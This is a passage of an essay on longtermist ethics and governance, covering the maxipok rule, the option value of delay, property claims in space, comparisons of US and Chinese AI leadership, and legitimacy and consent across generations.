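Whether a ban is illiberal depends on who imposes it and who can lift it. A parliament that imposed a 20-year ban on mining companies claiming asteroids would be using much the same powers it uses to restrict building on land. A ban meant to last for centuries is different, because it would have to stay in force even if voters changed their minds.

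### Counting only catastrophes

Another way to avoid valuing whole futures is to consider only the worst ones. The *maxipok* rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2013) defended it as a guide to action in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*.

*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which the rule goes wrong. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, reducing the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times. Let P₀ and P₁ be the chances of avoiding catastrophe without and with the world government, and let K₀ and K₁ be the values of the future if humanity avoids it. With catastrophe at 0 and K₀ at 1, the world government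 changes expected value by

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Maxipok considers only the change in P, so it recommends the world government.

Defenders of maxipok reply that it is a rule of thumb, so one counterexample can't refute it. It only has to give good answers more often than other simple rules. It is also easier to agree on, since rival governments with very different ideas of a good future might still cooperate to avoid ending the world. This makes the rule attractive for choices that mainly affect the risk of extinction.

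But an existential catastrophe can also be a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and deciding what counts as drastic requires a value judgement. In the invented case, slow has a 90% chance of avoiding extinction and fast has 70%, so the rule seems to favour slow. If a civilisation that stayed like today's forever also counted as a catastrophe, slow's chance of an OK outcome would fall to 50%, while fast's would remain 70%.

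### When is it worth waiting?

If we don't know which future is best, it seems sensible to keep our options open. Suppose a government must choose between two permanent rules for the treatment of digital minds. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the first rule is right. The right rule would lead to a future worth 100, and the wrong one to a future worth 20. Choosing the first rule now has an expected value of

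(0.6 × 100) + (0.4 × 20) = 68.

The government could instead spend one period on research and then choose. Whether it should wait depends on how much would be lost by waiting and on what happens in the meantime.

| During the wait | Expected value before the cost of delay | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Research always identifies the right rule | 100 | 32 |
| Research is right 80% of the time | 84 | 16 |
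| Research is right 60% of the time | 68 | 0 |
| Research is always right, but there is a 30% chance that a rival imposes the wrong rule first | 76 | 8 |

Research that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing here because it is no more reliable than the government's present guess. The last row shows that a delay preserves an option only if the right people still have it later. If they do, and they share our aims, a delay can't lower expected value as long as nothing is lost in the meantime. If something is lost, we need a scale to compare that loss with the benefit of waiting.

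Some people use option value to argue that we should prevent extinction even if the future might be terrible, because our descendants could always decide to end a bad civilisation. Critics answer that people in a terrible future would probably lack the power or the will to end it.

Scholars disagree about the benefits of waiting to settle space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, fears that the first country or company to claim that energy could outgrow all its rivals without a war, so he would consider delaying such claims. Goldstein and Salib prefer to create property rights soon, even if the first to arrive get them, because trade would then move resources to better uses. They point out that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel no longer dominate world markets despite their enormous early advantages. But the American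 government had to break up Standard Oil, and it might not be able to break up a company that controlled far more energy than the Earth receives.

### A future under the Chinese Communist Party

Comparisons of actual governments often combine claims about welfare with claims about the capacity for moral progress. One supporter of an American lead in AI has compared it with a lead for the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) from a fairly utilitarian perspective. On welfare, the supporter judges the CCP less harshly than one might expect. Superintelligent planners might avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. Rulers whom nobody could overthrow might allow more free speech, though entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely done so. The average person might live fairly well. Even the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans would hardly affect a welfare total that included trillions of later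 people.

The case for an American lead then rests largely on moral progress, along with the expectation that the United States would do more to prevent an AI takeover. If the best futures are unlike anything we can now imagine, a society open to new ideas has a better chance of finding them. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but is freer and more pluralistic, which suggests that institutions explain the difference.

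Critics object that this treats the CCP's outlook as fixed, when it has changed radically several times in the past century. Western countries might not stay liberal. A nominally communist party might also share wealth more widely than private owners of AI would, though its leaders might neglect people who had neither economic value nor a vote. A reader of one of Forethought's essays worries that competition could derail philosophical progress more easily in a decentralised world.

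The capacity for moral progress is also hard to measure independently. Part of the evidence offered for the West's advantage is that utilitarianism and effective altruism are more popular there. One critic answered that belief in eternal divine punishment is also more common there. Researchers then reported an online survey in which 16–19% of Chinese respondents and about 10–14% of American respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment. Both sides judged a society's capacity to improve by how many of its people already held views they considered right or wrong.

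### Legitimacy and consent

Many people would condemn persecuting a minority even if it barely changed total welfare. They might also object to rulers who took power by force, even if everyone was better off as a result. For them, a regime's legitimacy, or right to rule, matters apart from its results.

One could include legitimacy in a measure by counting an illegitimate seizure of power as a flaw in the history that follows, but enough extra welfare could then make up for it. Someone who treats legitimacy as a limit on what anyone may do would reject the seizure whatever it achieved, without needing to evaluate any futures.

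Such a limit can rule out regimes, but it may not be enough to choose among the rest. A race to build superintelligence exposes billions of people to a risk they never accepted, while a worldwide halt binds people who oppose it. Neither would be legitimate if everyone had to consent, but either might be if a large majority vote were enough.

Legitimacy might conflict with long-run value less often than it seems. Some philosophers argue that governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preventing catastrophes. They think voters could accept this policy, and that it would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave the far future overwhelming weight.

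Later generations can't consent to what we do now. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt argues that securing their freedom can justify some restrictions on ours, though he expects that protecting their freedom and protecting ours will largely coincide. Where they conflict, we would have to weigh one generation's freedom against another's, which is much like weighing their welfare.

Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force and not of right". By that standard, a moratorium on AI or a property claim in space would lapse unless each generation renewed it. But a right to refuse renewal protects later generations only from decisions they can still undo.
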